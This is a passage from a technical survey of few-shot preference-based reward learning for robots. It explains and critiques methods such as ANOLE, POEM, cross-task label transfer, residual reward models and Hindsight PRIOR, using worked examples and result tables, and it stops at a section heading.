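1. **Pretrain the policy.** Each pretraining task gets its own Gaussian distribution over embeddings. Soft Actor-Critic trains these distributions together with the policy, and a penalty keeps them close to a standard normal distribution.
2. **Train a preference predictor.** A network g(s, a; z) gives each state and action a score that depends on the task. The scores are summed over segments of 64 steps and go into the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts how a person who wants task z would answer.
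3. **Draw candidates.** On the new task, the program draws a list of embeddings from the pretraining tasks' distributions.
4. **Ask and count.** After each answer, the program adds a mismatch to every candidate for which the predictor expected the opposite answer.
5. **Choose.** After the last query, the robot runs the policy with the candidate that has the fewest mismatches.

To choose queries, ANOLE uses a measure of uncertainty called Berlekamp's volume. Suppose a candidate has m mismatches so far, r queries remain, and at most E answers in total are wrong. If this candidate is the right one, at most E − m of the remaining answers can be wrong. Its volume is the number of ways to place those errors:

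volume = C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, E − m)

Here C(r, j) is the number of ways to pick j queries out of r. A candidate with more than E mismatches has a volume of zero. The total uncertainty is the sum of all the candidates' volumes.

Each query divides this total volume into two parts, one for each possible answer. Ren and colleagues prove that the two parts always add up to the volume before the query, so the best query is the one that divides it most evenly. ANOLE draws 100 random pairs of clips from stored experience and picks the pair whose larger part is smallest.

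Suppose the example with eight speeds has a budget of six queries and allows for one error. Each candidate starts with a volume of 7, for a total of 56. The person again gets the first answer wrong.

| Query (km/h) | Answer | No mismatches | One mismatch | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 4 (wrong) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 28 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 12 |
| 4 or 5 | 5 | none | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
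| 5 or 6 | 6 | none | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 6 or 7 | 6 | none | 6 | 1 |

The third query repeats the first, because that pair again gives the most even split. The new answer contradicts the old one and brings 5 to 8 back level with 4. Five queries happen to be enough here, but the worst case takes seven, because clips at a steady speed can cut the list at only one point and often can't divide the volume in half.

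Ren and colleagues allow for two wrong answers in ten queries. By their formula, this allows a list of 18 candidates, which limits how closely ANOLE can match a new task. If the task is to run in a given direction and the candidates' directions are uniformly random, the closest of the 18 will be off by about 9 degrees on average, even if every answer is correct.

### Results with simulated and human answers

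The experiments use six families of simulated locomotion tasks. Tasks within a family differ in whether the robot should run forward or backward, or in its target speed, direction, or location. Each new task gets ten queries, and a program flips each synthetic label with a probability of 20%. At this rate, about a third of tasks get more than two wrong answers, which is more than ANOLE allows for.

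Ren and colleagues compared ANOLE with four alternatives. The first was the plain elimination described above, and the second asked random queries but still counted mismatches. The other two were versions of PEARL with an inference network that takes comparisons as input, one of them trained on labels with deliberate errors. ANOLE did clearly better than the first two. The random-query method still beat both versions of PEARL, which suggests that a large part of ANOLE's improvement over PEARL came from replacing the inference network with a list of candidates.

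ANOLE's use of Berlekamp's volume to choose queries helps mainly when people make careless mistakes on easy queries. When the answers had no errors, plain elimination did as well as ANOLE. When the program answered with Bradley-Terry noise, ANOLE, plain elimination and random queries did about equally well, because that noise mainly affects pairs that are nearly tied, and most of the query pairs were easy to tell apart.

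The human answers contained fewer errors than the simulated labels. Ren and colleagues ran 20 trials with human answers on each of three task families, for 600 queries in total, and 6.2% of the answers were wrong. If errors are independent, about half of all ten-query sessions would contain none. The robot performed better than it had with 20% errors, but the study included no human trials of plain elimination or random queries, so we can't tell how much ANOLE's error tolerance contributed.

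The human test was also easy in other ways. Participants saw the robot's path as a line on a flat plot, next to an arrow showing the direction they had been assigned. Two of the three families had only two tasks, forward and backward, so one correct answer to a clear query would have been enough to identify the task. The test shows that people can answer such queries accurately, but it gives little evidence about whether ten answers can convey a goal that a person has in mind and can't draw as an arrow.

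### POEM: an embedding in which distance predicts preference

ANOLE needs a separate predictor to infer what an answer implies about z. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) introduces POEM, a method that arranges the embeddings so that their positions already contain this information.

Take three tasks with embeddings z₀, z₁ and z₂, and let S be a measure of similarity between embeddings. Run the best policies for tasks 1 and 2, and judge both by the goal of task 0. The embedding preserves preference order if

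S(z₀, z₁) ≥ S(z₀, z₂) exactly when the policy for task 1 is preferred to the policy for task 2.

In the walking example, a person who wants 6 km/h prefers walking at 5 to walking at 3, so the embedding for 6 must be more similar to the one for 5 than to the one for 3. An ordinary embedding doesn't have to satisfy this. It could put the eight speeds in any order, and the policy would work as long as each speed had its own z, but an answer would no longer narrow the possible z to one region of the space.

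Pretraining fits an encoder, which turns data from a task into an embedding, and a decoder, which turns the embedding into a policy. Xu and Zhu combine four losses:

- A policy loss trains the decoder to produce the best policy for each task.
- A reward loss makes it possible to reconstruct the task's true reward from the embedding.
- A regularisation loss keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution.
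- A preference loss enforces the ordering. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with similarities in place of total rewards, so that exp(S(z₀, z₁)) / (exp(S(z₀, z₁)) + exp(S(z₀, z₂))) should predict which of the two policies does better on task 0.

The encoder can't process a person's answers directly, so POEM also searches through candidates. It picks two embeddings, z′ and z″, and the person compares the behaviour of their policies. If the person prefers the policy for z′, the task they want should be more similar to z′ than to z″, so POEM discards the candidates for which this is false. It chooses the pair that leaves the fewest candidates in the worse case. This is the same halving as in the example with eight speeds, except that POEM counts candidates rather than measuring volumes.

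Xu and Zhu prove a guarantee for this search. Write ε for the size of the errors in the person's answers. After k queries, the probability density at the right embedding is at least its original density divided by

C₁ × (1/2)ᵏ + C₂ × log((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε))

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. If ε is zero, the second term vanishes and the first halves with every query, so the candidates converge on the right embedding. If ε is 0.1, the second term is 0.41 × C₂ however many queries the person answers, and beyond a certain point more queries no longer improve the guarantee.

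The logarithm is the gap in similarity at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.5 + ε. This suggests that the theorem allows for wrong answers when two options are nearly equal, and POEM's rule for discarding candidates has a matching tolerance. This tolerance seems to offer no protection against a wrong answer on an obvious pair, which is the kind of mistake ANOLE was designed to handle.

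The theorem also assumes that the embedding preserves preference order, that the embeddings of new tasks follow the same normal distribution as those in pretraining, and that the decoder produces the best policy for each task. It therefore shows that the search works if pretraining has succeeded, but not whether pretraining succeeds for a given set of tasks.

Xu and Zhu tested POEM with up to ten queries on tasks that varied the target speed of a two-legged or four-legged runner or the direction of a simulated humanoid, and on ML10, the Meta-World split with ten training tasks. They report state-of-the-art performance and substantial improvements over the baselines.

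### Should the robot adapt its reward or its policy?

Hejna and Sadigh chose to adapt the reward because they expected policy adaptation to suffer from the optimisation problems of policy gradients and dynamic programming. This is a good argument against changing a policy's weights from a few human answers. It applies less to ANOLE and POEM, which do the difficult optimisation during pretraining, when rewards are known and nobody has to answer queries. On the new task, both methods only select among behaviours the robot has already learned.

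Picking one of 18 candidates takes about 4.2 bits of information, so ten answers leave some room for errors. Hejna and Sadigh's method needed about 100 queries to learn a new running speed, while POEM's tests on a similar family of tasks stopped at ten. The experiments are too different to give an exact ratio, but POEM should need fewer queries because it only has to choose among speeds.

ANOLE's preference predictor contains a reward model, g(s, a; z), so the two approaches are closer than they first appear. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues pretrained the policy on g(s, a; z), learned from comparisons, instead of on the true rewards. This version still did much better than the two versions of PEARL trained on true rewards. Once ANOLE has found z, the robot could also train a new policy on g(s, a; z), as Hejna and Sadigh's robot does with its reward model. The real disagreement is about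 whether to rely on the pretrained policy.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded behaviour without rewards to pretrain a feature vector B(s, a) and a policy that takes a vector z as input and is meant to maximise the reward z · B(s, a). z is then found from comparisons by fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. With the features fixed, this problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

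One method searches for z alone, and the other also fine-tunes the features and the policy during the search. The table compares both with OPRL, the strongest of the paper's baselines on these tasks. OPRL learns a reward model from comparisons and then trains a policy on it. Each figure is the average return over four tasks, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons per task.

| Robot | Search for z only | Search and fine-tuning | OPRL |
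|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 533 | 763 | 254 |
| Four-legged walker | 663 | 847 | 631 |
| Point moving to a goal | 69 | 571 | 338 |

Searching without fine-tuning beat OPRL on both walkers but did far worse on the point tasks, while fine-tuning helped on all three robots. Yang and colleagues explain that pretraining uses no information about the target task, so the z that best fits the answers can lie far from the embeddings of the clips people compared. The pretrained policy was therefore a good starting point but usually needed fine-tuning.

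They also tried fitting a separate reward network to the comparisons and using it to guide the fine-tuning. This scored 714 on the four-legged walker, compared with 847 when the comparisons shaped the embedding directly. The result favours inferring an embedding over learning a reward from scratch, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Hejna and Sadigh, whose reward model starts from meta-learned weights. The 2,000 comparisons used are also far from few-shot, but in a separate test on the same walker, cutting the budget to 200 lowered the fine-tuned method's performance by only about 10%.

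A robot can also adapt without searching for z. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer that takes the comparisons and the current state as input. New answers change its actions without changing its weights. They report performance comparable to that of similar methods trained with full rewards, on tasks including navigation and continuous control. They assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

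### When the new task is outside the embedding space

Suppose the person in the walking example wants 12 km/h, but the candidate speeds still range from 1 to 8 km/h. The person will pick the faster clip every time, just as someone who wants 8 km/h would. ANOLE will infer 8 km/h without a single mismatch, and further queries can't reveal the error unless a clip shows the robot moving faster than 8 km/h.

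If the person wants the robot to jump, their answers may not fit any of the candidate speeds. The mismatches will then accumulate, which could serve as a warning, but ANOLE still returns the candidate with the fewest mismatches. Ren and colleagues restrict the candidates to embeddings from pretraining because the policy has never learned what to do with others and might behave unpredictably. This restriction also limits the robot to behaviours close to those it already knows.

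A reward model has no such fixed list. If the pretrained weights are wrong for the new task, enough answers can in principle correct them, and the robot can then learn a behaviour it has never produced. This takes more queries and more practice, and a poor prior may cause negative transfer. Yang and colleagues compromise between the two approaches by fine-tuning the embedding and the policy.

Other task-embedding methods have the same limit. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues) says that they often struggle with tasks outside the training distribution, even when they can observe rewards. ANOLE also requires that only the reward change between tasks, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. This rules out, for example, training on doors and then opening a drawer.

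ANOLE's tests stayed within the training distribution in this sense. New tasks differed from old ones only in direction, speed or location, and the forward-and-backward families contained only two tasks. POEM's test on Meta-World is more demanding. If Xu and Zhu used the benchmark's standard split, with its unseen test tasks, POEM had to handle new kinds of task, not just new goals. However, they measured accumulated reward, which a robot arm can collect by moving toward an object without finishing the task. Hejna and Sadigh's evidence for transfer to new kinds of task is stronger because they measured how often their robot succeeded on unseen manipulation tasks, although their method needed far more queries.

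## Reusing a source task's labels or an existing reward function

Hejna and Sadigh's reward model learns from 1.5 million labels on earlier tasks, while ANOLE and POEM need a policy pretrained on a family of tasks. Two other methods need much less. Cross-task preference alignment converts six labels from one earlier task, the source task, into labels for the target task. A residual reward model uses the person's answers to correct a rough reward function, which may be a single line of code.

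### Matching segments by their distances

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes four segments from a source task, such as pressing a button. Two come from a policy that already works and two from a policy that acts at random. Comparing every pair gives six labels. The target task, such as opening a drawer, has recorded behaviour but no labels. If a program can match target segments to source segments, it can transfer the labels.

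Directly measuring the similarity between source and target segments works badly because an arm pressing a button and an arm pulling a drawer pass through different positions. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this by comparing only distances within each task. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) describe two robots that each have three states arranged in a line. The states may look nothing alike, but the two lines have the same internal geometry. If the source segments lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the target segments lie at 10, 11 and 13, matching them in order preserves all three distances.

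The program searches for a matching matrix T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between source segment xᵢ and target segment yⱼ. Every segment has the same total weight to distribute. The best matrix minimises

Σ |d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(yⱼ, yⱼ′)|² Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′

summed over all pairs of source segments and all pairs of target segments. If xᵢ goes with yⱼ and xᵢ′ goes with yⱼ′, the two source segments should be as far apart as the two target segments. Here d is the ordinary Euclidean distance between whole segments, with the states and actions of all 50 time steps taken together. The solver also favours spreading the weights out, which speeds up the computation and produces partial matches.

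### Turning source labels into target labels

Suppose there are only two segments per task. In x₁ the arm presses the button and in x₂ it moves at random, so the person prefers x₁. In y₁ the arm opens the drawer and in y₂ it moves at random. The matching matrix is:

| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A label of 0 means that the first segment of a pair is better, and 1 means that the second is. The source label for (x₁, x₂) is therefore 0, and for (x₂, x₁) it is 1. The label for a target pair is a weighted sum of the source labels, where each weight is the product of two matches:

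- For (y₁, y₂), the source pair (x₁, x₂) has weight 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and (x₂, x₁) has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The sum is 0.16 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.
- For (y₂, y₁), the weights change places, and the sum is 0.01 × 0 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.16.

Both sums are below 0.5, so rounding them immediately would mark whichever segment comes first as better. Liu and colleagues therefore first rescale the labels so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then set everything above 0.5 to 1 and everything else to 0. In this example, y₁ is then correctly preferred in both orders.

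This normalisation discards information about how good the match was. With weights of 0.26 and 0.24 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, the matching is close to a guess and the two sums are 0.058 and 0.068. Rescaling still turns them into the same confident labels of 0 and 1.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

Some transferred labels will be wrong, and a wrong label pushes an ordinary reward model in exactly the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues' reward model outputs a mean and a variance for each reward instead of a single number. Training adds up three terms:

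1. The usual cross-entropy loss, computed from the mean rewards.
2. The same loss computed from rewards drawn at random around those means, averaged over five draws and given a smaller weight.
3. A penalty when the variance becomes too small. Without it, the model could reduce the second term by shrinking the variance to zero, which would turn it back into an ordinary reward model.

The second term makes it harder for the model to fit a few odd labels through small, precise differences in reward, because the random draws blur those differences. When Liu and colleagues randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of correct synthetic labels, this model clearly outperformed the ordinary one at the higher error rates. Random errors are easier to handle, however, because they conflict with correct labels on similar segments. If the matching is systematically wrong, the errors are consistent with one another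 and can't be detected from the loss.

### Results on ten task pairs

The target policies learn only from recorded data. The first eight task pairs are from Meta-World, and the last two are from Robomimic, a benchmark of manipulation data recorded by human operators. The table shows label accuracy and success rates, averaged over five runs. The last column gives results for an ordinary reward model trained on 100 to 1,000 correct synthetic labels from the target task.

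| Source task | Target task | Accuracy of transferred labels | Success, ordinary reward model | Success, robust reward model | Success with correct target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | Window Open | 87.0% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Button Press | Door Close | 78.0% | 59.6% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Button Press | Drawer Open | 76.6% | 80.8% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| Button Press | Sweep Into | 69.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
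| Faucet Close | Window Open | 87.0% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Faucet Close | Door Close | 72.0% | 72.8% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Faucet Close | Drawer Open | 77.0% | 79.2% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Faucet Close | Sweep Into | 68.4% | 71.6% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Square | Can | 70.0% | 32.8% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Square | Lift | 63.2% | 62.0% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

On average, the robust model achieved 93% of the success rate that correct labels gave. With an ordinary reward model, labels transferred by direct similarity gave an average success rate of 38% on the Meta-World pairs, compared with 77% for labels transferred by Gromov-Wasserstein matching. Labels tended to be more accurate when the two tasks were more alike, and Liu and colleagues say that performance declines when the tasks differ greatly, as in simulated locomotion.

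Using 8 or 16 source segments instead of 4 didn't improve the labels. This makes sense if the source task shows little more than which of two groups of segments is better, since four segments are enough for that.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues replaced 5 to 20 of 100 transferred labels with correct target labels on Door Close, Window Open and Lift. The combination beat an ordinary reward model trained on the correct labels alone, by the widest margin when there were fewest correct labels. On Window Open, 5 correct and 95 transferred labels outperformed 100 correct ones. However, only the combination used the robust reward model, so part of its advantage may come from that model.

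The method needs no target labels for the matching, but collecting the recorded target data took many labels or demonstrations. The Meta-World data came from running PEBBLE on the target task itself with 2,000 to 8,000 synthetic labels, and the Robomimic data consist of 300 human demonstrations per task. A robot facing a truly new task would have neither kind of data, and Liu and colleagues don't test the method on data collected without knowledge of the target task.

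### The mirror-image problem

A matching based only on internal distances can be backwards. If three segments lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, reversing their order preserves every distance. With two segments per task, each task has only one distance, so a matrix that matches x₁ mostly with y₂ fits just as well as the one above and reverses the label. The published algorithm starts with equal weights, and with only two segments it would never change them. The example above shows how labels transfer once a good matching exists, but the distances alone could not have produced that matching.

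Four segments per task can settle the direction, though only through a rather indirect clue. Let the two good source segments be a distance g apart and the two bad ones b apart, and let G and B be the same distances in the target task. Assume that within each task every good segment is equally far from every bad one. If we match each segment with exactly one other, the cost of the reversed matching minus the cost of the correct one is

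¼ (g − b)(G − B)

The correct matching fits better than the reversed one only if this is positive, which means the good segments must be more varied than the bad ones in both tasks, or less varied in both. Suppose the successful button presses are 1 apart and the random movements are 3 apart. If the failed drawer attempts are only 1 apart because the arm always gets stuck in the same place, and the successful ones are 3 apart, the reversed matching fits perfectly. Every label comparing a successful drawer attempt with a failed one is then wrong.

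In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used the same distance to train one robot to imitate another with a different body. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the method recovers the best behaviour only up to transformations that preserve distances, such as rotations and reflections. They ran it from several random starting points to find a run that worked. Identifying that run requires some other way of recognising success, which a robot with no target labels doesn't have.

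A more basic limitation is that the algorithm receives the target segments but no description of the target task. Given a recording in which a robot both opens and closes a drawer, it would produce the same labels whether the person wanted the drawer open or closed. The reward would be wrong for at least one of these goals, and better matching could not fix this.

Liu and colleagues' task pairs don't test this. None of them uses one set of recordings for two opposite goals, and the recordings came from robots that were already learning the target task or from people demonstrating it. All the accuracies are above 50%, so correct labels outnumbered reversed ones in every pair. But an average of 70% could mean errors scattered throughout, or mostly correct batches mixed with some reversed ones. The second may have happened in Button Press to Door Close, where the ordinary reward model had a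 success rate of 59.6% with a standard deviation of 49.1 points, so some runs succeeded most of the time and others hardly ever. With correct labels, the deviation was 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the variability to randomness in reinforcement learning and the lack of target labels, and don't report accuracy for each run.

A few target queries could fix a reversed matching if the program used them to choose its direction. If the person compares a segment from each group and errs 10% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. Adding the answers to the transferred labels, as in the test above, is a much weaker correction, because five true answers are then outnumbered by 95 labels that may all be reversed.

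Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, argue that distances between raw states and actions are also unreliable when tasks differ. They train an encoder on labelled source tasks to represent the difference between two segments as a point, and match pairs by the distance between these points. They give less weight to labels from doubtful matches, which retains some of the information that Liu and colleagues' normalisation discards. They report better results than earlier transfer methods. Matching by distance in a learned space doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity, because swapping the two segments in every pair reverses all the differences but leaves the distances between them unchanged. However, Wang and colleagues also carry over a reward model from the source tasks, which does contain information about which direction is better.

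*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a recogniser on labelled source tasks and uses it to label demonstrations of the target task, with 96.4% accuracy in simulation. This avoids matching, but it requires a fixed list of possible preferences and demonstrations that already show them.

### A prior reward with a learned correction

Often a person can describe part of what a task requires without being able to write a complete reward function. *Residual Reward Models* keeps such a partial reward fixed and adds a learned correction, the residual:

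r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here r⁰ is the prior reward and r′, the residual, is a neural network trained on comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss. The residual also takes the value of r⁰ as an input. Queries and policy training follow PEBBLE, but without its exploration phase, because the prior already gives the robot a reward to train on.

In the drawer example, r⁰ could be minus the distance from the gripper to the handle. A robot trained on this reward alone would hover at the handle. The person's answers would then only need to train the residual to score opening the drawer above hovering.

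One can derive the formula by assuming that the true reward follows a Gaussian distribution centred on r⁰. The most probable reward given the answers then minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty proportional to r′². This distribution resembles the Gaussian prior that Xu and colleagues found in MAML's starting weights, but it is centred on a reward function instead of a set of weights. The implementation replaces the penalty with a hard limit that keeps r′ between −1 and 1.

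Enough answers can overcome a penalty of fixed strength, but not the limit on the residual. If the prior gives hovering 3 more reward per step than opening, the residual can subtract at most 1 from hovering and add at most 1 to opening, so hovering still gets 1 more. To guard against this, the method scales down priors whose values vary too widely.

The experiments use three kinds of prior:

- **Hand-written rewards** penalise the distance from hand to object and from object to goal. For walking robots, they penalise only a torso that isn't upright.
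- **Language-model rewards** are code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task and the source code of its environment, without seeing the true reward. The researchers took the best of five attempts that ran and didn't revise it.
- **Imitation rewards** come from inverse reinforcement learning on at least 50 demonstrations, recorded from a policy that had been trained on the true reward.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

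The method learned faster than PEBBLE with each of the three priors, on four Meta-World tasks, two walking tasks and camera-based versions of two arm tasks. On Meta-World, when the robot had access to object positions, GPT-5's rewards worked best and the imitation rewards worked worst. With camera images, the imitation rewards worked best, partly because they came with a pretrained image encoder.

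The residual was essential. Policies trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time on Button Press and Door Unlock, while the full method reached 100%, even when the prior measured only the distance from hand to object. On the camera-based tasks, the hand-written and language-model priors alone gave success rates near zero because they couldn't use the object's current position.

The main Meta-World runs used 5,000 or 10,000 synthetic labels, far beyond a few-shot budget. A test closer to that budget used 5 queries per session instead of 50, or about 500 in total. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the method still reached at least 85% with hand-written or GPT-5 priors. The imitation prior performed poorly, probably because demonstrations cover only a small part of what the robot may encounter.

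A good prior also reduced the harm from wrong labels. With 10% of labels reversed on Button Press, the baseline, a method related to PEBBLE, succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a hand-written prior raised this to 99%, and adding an imitation prior raised it to 47%. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 2% for the baseline, 46% with the hand-written prior and 29% with the imitation prior.

Five volunteers also answered 400 queries on Window Open, where the hand-to-object prior led to faster learning and higher success than PEBBLE. The interface displayed each segment's total reward as a reference, which wouldn't be available on a truly new task. Both methods benefited from this, and the volunteers didn't always follow the displayed totals.

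In the real-robot tests, policies trained in simulation controlled a Franka arm without further training. The table shows success rates after different amounts of training in simulation.

| Task | Simulation steps | PEBBLE | Residual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
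| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

On Reach and Push, the prior mainly reduced the amount of training needed, and PEBBLE eventually performed nearly as well. On Pick-and-Reach, PEBBLE never succeeded. The labels were synthetic, with 50 added every 5,000 steps, so these results show that the learned behaviour works on a physical arm but not that a few human labels are enough to teach it.

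### What happened with poor priors

The researchers also tried priors that were useless or wrong. With a prior of zero everywhere, the method initially learned more slowly than PEBBLE, because it had neither a useful prior nor an exploration phase. The method still worked when the prior was random noise.

One test reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the button. A policy trained on this reward alone failed, but the full method reached 100% on Button Press. The residual takes the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour and reverse them. Its agreement with the true preferences rose to nearly 100% within 50,000 steps and about 500 answers. On Door Unlock, the method could also correct the reversed prior, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which is a case of negative transfer.

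A reversed prior is an easier test than it seems because it uses the right quantities with the wrong sign. Priors that reward the wrong behaviour are more likely in practice. GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker added points for speed, posture and height, so a robot standing still at the right height received half the maximum reward. The true reward multiplies posture by speed, so standing still earns much less. The residual first had to cancel the reward for standing, and the robot learned more slowly than with the simple upright-torso prior.

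A bad prior also affects which behaviour the person sees. If it makes the robot hover, both clips in a query may show hovering, and no answer can reveal that opening the drawer would be better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses this by comparing the current policy's behaviour with that of a separate reference policy, which may be mediocre. It also learns an additive correction, but changes how the correction fits the answers. When the prior already ranks a pair correctly, the loss discourages correcting the reward of either behaviour. When the prior ranks the pair wrongly, the loss discourages changing the reward of the preferred behaviour, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. These restrictions fade during training, in case the prior is wrong in some other way.

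Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, where the initial reward leads to very poor behaviour. It did substantially better than fitting a correction with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which they equate with the residual reward model. The method works best when the initial reward's main fault is rewarding bad behaviour too highly, and it requires a reference policy that shows the person different behaviour.

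## Priors built from the structure of the task itself

A residual reward model requires someone to guess part of the reward in advance. A weaker prior assumes only that a few moments in each segment determine which segment a person prefers, and that a program can find those moments in data from the robot's own practice on the target task. For example, if a person prefers a segment because the drawer opened at the end, most of that segment's reward should go to the last moment.

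The reward model starts from random weights on every task, so this approach is not meta-learning. The researchers build an assumption about how people judge behaviour into the loss function, and only that assumption carries over between tasks. A robot can therefore use such a prior on its first task, but the prior does not improve as the robot learns more tasks.

### PRIOR in a gridworld

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) introduced PRIOR (PRIor Over Rewards), which adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss.

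One term, the reconstruction prior, comes from a transformer that learns to predict the last state of a segment from the states before it. The transformer takes a weighted average of information from those earlier states, using attention weights that add up to 1. PRIOR treats a state with a high weight as important. The added loss measures how far these weights are from the softmax of the segment's predicted rewards, which converts the rewards into shares that also add up to 1. For example, suppose four states have attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Rewards of −0.9, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.9 produce almost exactly these shares, so the loss is close to zero. The loss always favors giving the most important state the highest reward, even if the person rejected the segment because of what happened there.

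The proxy-labelling prior is meant to correct this. A second transformer takes both segments of a query as input and predicts the person's answer. The gradient of its output with respect to each step shows how much that step contributed to the prediction. PRIOR makes the positive gradients in the rejected segment negative, then trains the reward model to distribute reward across both segments accordingly. The second transformer is trained only on the person's answers, so this term adds no new information about the task. It helps because the transformer processes whole segments, while the reward model processes one step at a time.

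Verma and Metcalf computed both priors from symbols, which are true-or-false statements about the state, because people tend to reason in such terms. They tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid, with symbols for the four edges and four corners. The agent started in the upper left corner and had to reach the lower right one as quickly as possible. A program answered each query by choosing the segment with the smaller average distance to the goal.

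With 40 queries about segments of eight steps, PRIOR learned a reward that was negative everywhere, fell with distance from the goal and led the agent to it. PEBBLE needed 96 queries. When PRIOR used the agent's raw observations instead of symbols, the agent still reached the goal, but the learned reward was less like the true one. However, the symbols gave PRIOR a lot of information, since one of the eight symbols was the goal.

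The gap between 40 and 96 queries is also hard to interpret. After 40 queries, PEBBLE's reward already fell with distance from the goal. Its fault was being positive everywhere, which gives the agent more reward for taking longer. Neither comparisons between segments of equal length nor PRIOR's two added terms can detect such a constant shift, because a softmax doesn't change when every reward rises by the same amount. PRIOR's rewards must have got the right sign from some other detail of its training, perhaps the limit that keeps them between −1 and 1.

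Verma and Metcalf then forced the rewards of both methods to be negative. Now both found the best policy, so the prior no longer saved any queries. It still produced a reward function closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE. They call the study preliminary.

### From attention to reward targets

Verma and Metcalf presented a simpler and more general version, Hindsight PRIOR, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It drops the symbols and the proxy-labelling prior, but still estimates each moment's importance from the attention of a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change. It is called "hindsight" because it computes importance only after it has the whole segment.

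The method follows the PEBBLE loop and changes only how the reward model learns from the answers:

1. During the exploration phase, an encoder learns to compress each state into 32 numbers. A transformer learns to predict the next compressed state from all the states and actions before it, and keeps learning from the robot's stored experience every 2,000 steps.
2. The program feeds each labelled segment into the transformer and records the attention weights behind its final prediction. The importance αₜ of a time step is the weight on its state plus the weight on its action, averaged over the transformer's layers.
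3. The program adds up the segment's predicted rewards to get the total R, and gives each step a target reward of αₜ × R.
4. The reward model minimises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between its rewards and these targets.

Step 3 adapts return redistribution, a technique for tasks where the reward arrives late. The technique spreads the reward over the earlier steps that led to it. Usually the total reward is known, but here the reward model predicts it, and the prediction changes during training.

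Suppose the reward model gives each of four steps a reward of 0.5, for a total of 2.

| Step | Predicted reward | Importance | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The added loss is the average of the last column, 0.17. If the targets stay fixed during a training step, this loss raises the third reward and lowers the other three by the same total amount. In this simple case, the segment's total reward stays at 2, so the model's prediction of the person's answer doesn't change.

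This breaks the tie in the drawer example, where the rewards (3, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) fitted the person's answer equally well. If the three moments have importance 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the added losses are 4.38, 0.98 and 0.18, so training favours the reward for an open drawer.

The added loss can't teach a task by itself. If the reward is zero everywhere, its total is zero, so every target is zero and so is the loss. The loss is also zero for any reward proportional to importance, even a negative one, so −0.2, −0.4, −1.2 and −0.2 would fit the table's importance weights perfectly. Only the person's answers can show whether the important moment was good or bad. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the answers hardly counted, the robot learned nothing. They concluded that the targets point to important states but contain no information about the task, and the zero loss of an all-zero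 reward helps explain why.

Ignoring sign improves on the reconstruction prior. If a segment's total is negative, its most important moment now gets the most negative target instead of the highest reward. But all targets within a segment still have the same sign. If a robot gets a reward of 3 for grasping a block and −2 for then dropping it, the total is 1, so both moments get positive targets and the added loss penalizes the correct reward.

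### Results on Meta-World and DeepMind Control

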